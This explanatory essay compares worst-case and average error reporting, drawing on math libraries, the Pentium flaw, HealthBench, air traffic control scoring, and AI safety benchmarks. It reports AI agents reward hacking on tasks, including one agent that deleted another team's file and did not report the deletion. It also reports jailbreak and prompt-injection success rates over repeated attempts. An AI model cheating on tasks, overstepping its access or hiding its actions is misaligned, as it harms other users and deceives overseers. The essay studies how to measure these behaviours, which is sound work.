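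When harm is irreversible, the chance of any failure matters more than the number of failures. Suppose a single failure would be catastrophic and the public will accept at most a 1% chance of one in a year. At a million queries a day, the failure probability per query must then be below about 3 in 100 billion. For independent failures, the average failure rate would still be the right measure if anyone knew it that precisely. But confirming it by random testing would take about 110 billion tests without a failure, or 300 years of queries. Developers also could not learn from the first failure and correct the model, because the catastrophe would already have happened.

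### Worst-case thinking in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have long disagreed about when to assume the worst. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several arguments for assuming the worst and finds that people often confuse them.

According to one argument, the rarity of harmful outputs does not protect a developer against an adversary that searches for them. If ten clever people review the plans of a hostile AI system, the system will probably find a harmful plan that they overlook, because it selects for such plans. The same reasoning applies to a human attacker who searches for a prompt that produces a harmful answer.

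When failures come from a random process rather than a hostile one, their frequency matters most. For example, training can produce a model with bad goals, but the training algorithm is not designed to do so. If such models are rare among those that training might produce, the developer will probably not get one. For language models, ordinary users are closer to a random process and attackers are closer to a hostile one, so a single model can need both an average rate of harmful answers and a search for prompts that cause them.

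The essay also defends worst-case assumptions as a research method. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though this is seldom true. A system that stays private under that assumption also stays private under easier conditions. If no such system exists, they learn that they need another form of protection.

In the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, some readers doubt that this works for machine learning. One researcher expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and doubts that any technique then available could make language models fully resistant to attack. Another points out that the solution with the best worst case may still be unacceptable. For example, it could be a model that refuses every prompt. A third says the answer depends on the goal. In this commenter's view, perfect predictions under worst-case conditions are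 impossible, but it may be reasonable to ask that a robot never deliberately kill its owner, even if nobody yet knows how to ensure it.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for the worst prompt can find one so odd that no user would ever send it, or miss a common one by searching the wrong set of prompts. Forecasts avoid the first error but rely on future queries resembling past ones. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing the two methods' assumptions against each other when deciding whether to release a model.

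Another comment on the essay proposes a compromise in which all but a small share of cases must meet a limit, as engineers already require for website response times. Jones and colleagues' forecast for n queries is a limit of this kind, since only about one query in n should have a higher harm rate. A developer could require, for example, that at most one query in 100,000 has a harm rate above one in 1,000. This requirement limits how many queries are worth repeating, which a mean does not do, and a model can meet it more realistically than a strict worst-case requirement. But it holds only for the distribution the queries come from, and an attacker can look for the exceptions.

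## What published evaluations and rules ask for

Testers of mathematical function libraries have published worst cases for years. To find the sine of a number, a program calls a library, which usually calculates the answer from a polynomial. The library then rounds the answer to a number the computer can store. Testers measure the error in ulps (units in the last place), where one ulp is the gap between neighbouring storable numbers near the correct answer. A correctly rounded result is the storable number nearest to the exact answer, so its error is at most 0.5 ulp.

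### Error tables for function libraries

*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 libraries. A single-precision number has 32 bits, so a function with one such input has about 4.3 billion possible input values. A computer can check them all, so the survey's figures for these functions are exact worst cases. Functions with two inputs or in higher precision have too many possible input values to check them all, so for those the survey gives the largest error found by sampling. The table shows single-precision errors, in ulps, for five of the libraries.

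| Function | Type of figure | GNU | Intel | LLVM | Newlib | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Worst case | 0.561 | 0.546 | 0.500 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Exponential | Worst case | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.911 | 1.94 |
| Tangent | Worst case | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 3.48 | 3.10 |
| Power | Largest found | 0.817 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

When the search program cannot check every input, it splits the range of inputs in half, tests at least a million random inputs in each half, and keeps splitting the pieces with the largest errors. It also tries each library's worst input on all the other libraries. The survey prints the input that produced each error found by the search, so anyone can reproduce that error with a single calculation.

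A large worst-case error in ulps can be a small absolute error. For the Bessel function J₀, the worst single-precision error ranges from 0.678 ulp in Intel's library to 38 billion ulps in the least accurate library. J₀ repeatedly crosses zero, and one ulp is tiny near each crossing. This probably explains the 38 billion ulps, and the absolute error may be too small for most users to notice.

The tests that come with a library can be much less strict. According to *Errors in Math Functions*, a page of the GNU C Library manual, the library's test suite flags only errors above 9 ulps for most number formats. The survey lists four single-precision Bessel functions in that library with worst cases between 8.98 and 9.00 ulps, so it looks as if the developers improved them just enough to pass.

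Correct rounding is becoming more common. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, Zimmermann (2026) announced in February that all but four of the one-input functions in the 1999 C standard now had a correctly rounded double-precision version in at least one library. Zimmermann's announcement of the August 2026 edition reports more such functions in the GNU and LLVM libraries. Gladman and colleagues note that for single precision and most double-precision functions, correctly rounded reference versions run faster than current libraries.

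### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, traced inconsistent results in a calculation with prime numbers to his computer's Pentium processor. The Pentium computed a quotient one digit at a time, looking up each digit, from −2 to 2, in a table indexed by the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder. Five entries that should have been 2 were missing, and the chip read them as 0. If a division reached one of these entries, the later steps could not correct the mistake.

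The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374, an error of about 0.006%.

Intel calculated that the Pentium's division flaw affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. At first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM estimated that a spreadsheet user could encounter an error every 24 days, and stopped shipping computers containing the Pentium.

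These estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, mostly because the companies assumed different numbers of divisions. Intel's figures imply about 900 divisions a day and IBM's about four million. IBM also used numbers typical of spreadsheets instead of random ones, which raised the error rate to one in 100 million. Both companies estimated an average, and neither estimate applied to every user.

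Other critics thought the existence of the error mattered more than its frequency. Users expect a processor to divide any two numbers correctly, and the Pentium gave no warning when it failed. Someone who repeatedly needed one of the affected divisions would get the same wrong answer every time. In December, Intel agreed to replace the chip for any owner who asked. Lafage (2026), in a lecture on numerical precision, puts the cost of the recall at about $475 million.

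By the rule of three, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding the flaw, which would take seven and a half hours at a million checked divisions a second. Tests designed to reach every entry in the table would have needed far fewer divisions. A proof can cover every input. In 1995 AMD, Intel's competitor, worked with logicians who used a computer to prove that the division program of its K5 processor rounds correctly.

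### HealthBench and the worst of k answers

AI evaluations rarely report a worst case over inputs, but some report the worst of several answers to the same input. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model adds or deducts points for each criterion an answer meets. Because one dangerous answer can outweigh many good ones, OpenAI also reports a worst-at-k score, the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same conversation.

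To estimate it for one conversation, a tester samples n answers, with n at least k, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest as s₁, …, sₙ. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k answers from n, we have

worst-at-k = Σ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1)/C(n, k), summed over i from 1 to n − k + 1.

The fraction is the probability that sᵢ is the lowest of k answers chosen at random. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, three have 0.2 as their lowest score, two have 0.6 and one has 0.8, so the worst-at-2 score is 0.43. The worst-at-4 score is 0.2.

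HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, reports a worst-at-16 score, which takes the lowest score among 16 responses to each conversation and averages it over all conversations. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested at the time, had an average score of 60%, but its worst-at-16 score was about a third lower. A user who asks once will usually get a better answer than the worst-at-16 score suggests, but among many users asking similar questions, some will get the worse answers.

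Worst-at-k detects inconsistency between answers but can miss a consistent failure on a few conversations. A model that always scored 0 on 1% of conversations and 1 on the rest would have a worst-at-k score of 99% for every k. To find those conversations, a tester would have to look at the lowest scores before averaging.

### Air traffic control and the cost of each mistake

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on instructions from air traffic controllers to pilots. A model had to identify the action and details such as the aircraft's callsign, altitude and any condition on when to act. The usual score, F1, combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model found. It gives every detail equal weight, although a wrong altitude is far more dangerous than the wrong name for a control tower.

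Chang and colleagues gave each detail a weight w based on ratings from 40 controllers in three countries. For each action, their main score is

exp[ Σ wᵢ log(0.00001 + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ],

where mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered detail i and 0 if it did not. If a model misses a share f of the total weight, its score is about 10^(−5f). In one example, a wrong control tower reduces the score to 0.39 and a wrong altitude reduces it to 0.02. An ordinary weighted average gives 0.92 and 0.68 for the same mistakes, because the correct details compensate for the wrong one.

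| Model | F1 | Weighted average | Consequence-aware score | Instructions fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8.0% |

GPT-5.1 scores higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on F1 but lower on the consequence-aware score. The drop for GPT-5.4 occurs because correct details cannot compensate for missing ones. Weighting alone does not explain it, since the model's weighted average is higher than its F1. The size of the drop depends on the constant 0.00001. With 0.001 instead, the wrong altitude would score about 0.1. Chang and colleagues varied this constant and found the main rankings stable. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs also correlated more strongly with the consequence-aware score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44). The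 last column needs neither weights nor a constant, and gives an operator the clearest warning.

In a second test, the models judged whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly and how dangerous any mistake was. Of the 1,000 examples, 700 contained a mistake. GPT-4o mini underrated the danger of 459 of these mistakes, while Qwen-Plus underrated only 49, although their consequence-aware scores on the first test were almost equal. A model can also get a low count by exaggerating every risk. Llama-3.1-8B underrated 31 mistakes but assigned the right level of danger in only 24% of the examples.

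All these scores are averages over examples, so they do not bound the harm from the worst mistake. Chang and colleagues built the second test with equal numbers of ten kinds of example, so its scores also do not estimate how often mistakes occur in real radio traffic.

### Averages over 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The benchmark's headline figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that figure is 0.8%.

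The tracker's front page does not give rates for individual scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and each of 11 environments. With 25 scenarios, an environment's rate can still average over several of them.

The following example is hypothetical. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. With equal weights, its average is

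(20% + 24 × 0%)/25 = 0.8%.

A second agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario would have the same average. If a company's tasks all resembled the bad scenario, the first agent would cheat at 25 times the published rate, while the second would cheat at the published rate.

A rate also does not show how much damage each case of cheating did, because a run with a harmless shortcut counts the same as a run with a harmful one. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

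The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its own tests. The model can miss cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tells readers to treat the results as lower-bound estimates.

### Repeated attempts

For attacks on a model's safeguards, the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Gray Swan reports that 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who made 100 would have a 76% chance of at least one success.

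Some developers directly report results after repeated attempts. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's tests, gave results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63.0% with up to 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The lower observed rate with 100 attempts suggests that the model resisted some kinds of attack almost completely and was much weaker against others.

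System cards can also separate results by type of harm. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives the share of safe answers for each category of harmful request, so a reader can find the worst category. Neither kind of result covers every possible attack, but both show weaknesses that a single average would hide.

### What European rules and international standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether someone can repay a loan. These systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and have suitable protection against inputs designed to deceive them. The developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. The developer may choose a mean error, because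 Article 15 does not require a worst-case error or a certified bound. Other parts of the Act require developers to disclose circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, results for particular groups of people, which brings them closer to reporting the error for the worst category.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed later dates, up to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and up to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

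The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale harm. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of such harm, in numbers or in words. Their testers must try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities with at least the skill and resources of a realistic attacker, and developers must leave a safety margin for what the tests might miss. This comes close to reporting the worst result an attacker could get with a stated amount of effort, but the code does not require a bound over all inputs. The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them date from August 2026.

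The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove that a property holds throughout a stated domain, as researchers did for power grids and for ACAS Xu. One such property is that the output changes by no more than a set amount. Of the rules and standards described here, Part 2 comes closest to requiring a certified bound, but it lets the user choose the domain and the acceptable error. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

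The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist or work with a human crew. Applicants must define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and check that the trained model is stable throughout it. They must also test the model in adverse conditions and provide generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model's average error can be on new data than on its training data, usually with a stated probability, so it does not limit the worst-case error. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work.

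### Objections to publishing worst cases

One objection is that these measures require more testing. A worst-at-16 score needs at least 16 answers per question instead of one, and rates for individual scenarios need enough runs in each. To rule out a 20% cheating rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs 14 runs without cheating in each scenario, or 350 for all 25. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 runs per scenario, or 7,475 in total. However, a tester who has already collected results can publish them separately for each scenario with little extra work, even if the individual rates are uncertain.

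Comparisons can also mislead, because a developer who searches harder will find larger errors, which may make their model look worse. Gladman and colleagues reduce this problem by testing every library with the same search and the same set of bad inputs. Developers of AI models could likewise share attacks, or report the largest error found after a fixed number of attempts.

Random variation can also make the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose a hypothetical agent cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, and a tester runs each of 25 scenarios five times. There is a 99% chance that at least one scenario will show a cheating rate of 20% or more. The highest error in a sample cannot exceed the true worst case if the tester measures each error exactly, but when each error is an estimated rate, the highest estimate will often be too high. The tester can correct this by running the scenario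 with the highest rate again and publishing the rate from the new runs.

The most serious objection to publishing a worst case is that it can help attackers. A prompt that reliably gets a model to produce instructions for a weapon is dangerous to publish, while an input that makes a computed sine slightly wrong could do little harm. A tester can instead publish the type of harm, the success rate and the number of attempts, and send the prompt only to the developer. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, though it says it does this to keep them out of training data.

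When a prompt is withheld, readers cannot verify its reported success rate, whereas anyone with a Pentium could test Nicely's discovery. Giving the prompt to an independent tester, such as a government institute, would partly solve this. Withholding prompts also offers limited protection, because attackers can find their own. In a public competition that Gray Swan lists with its tracker, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got past a model's safeguards at least once.
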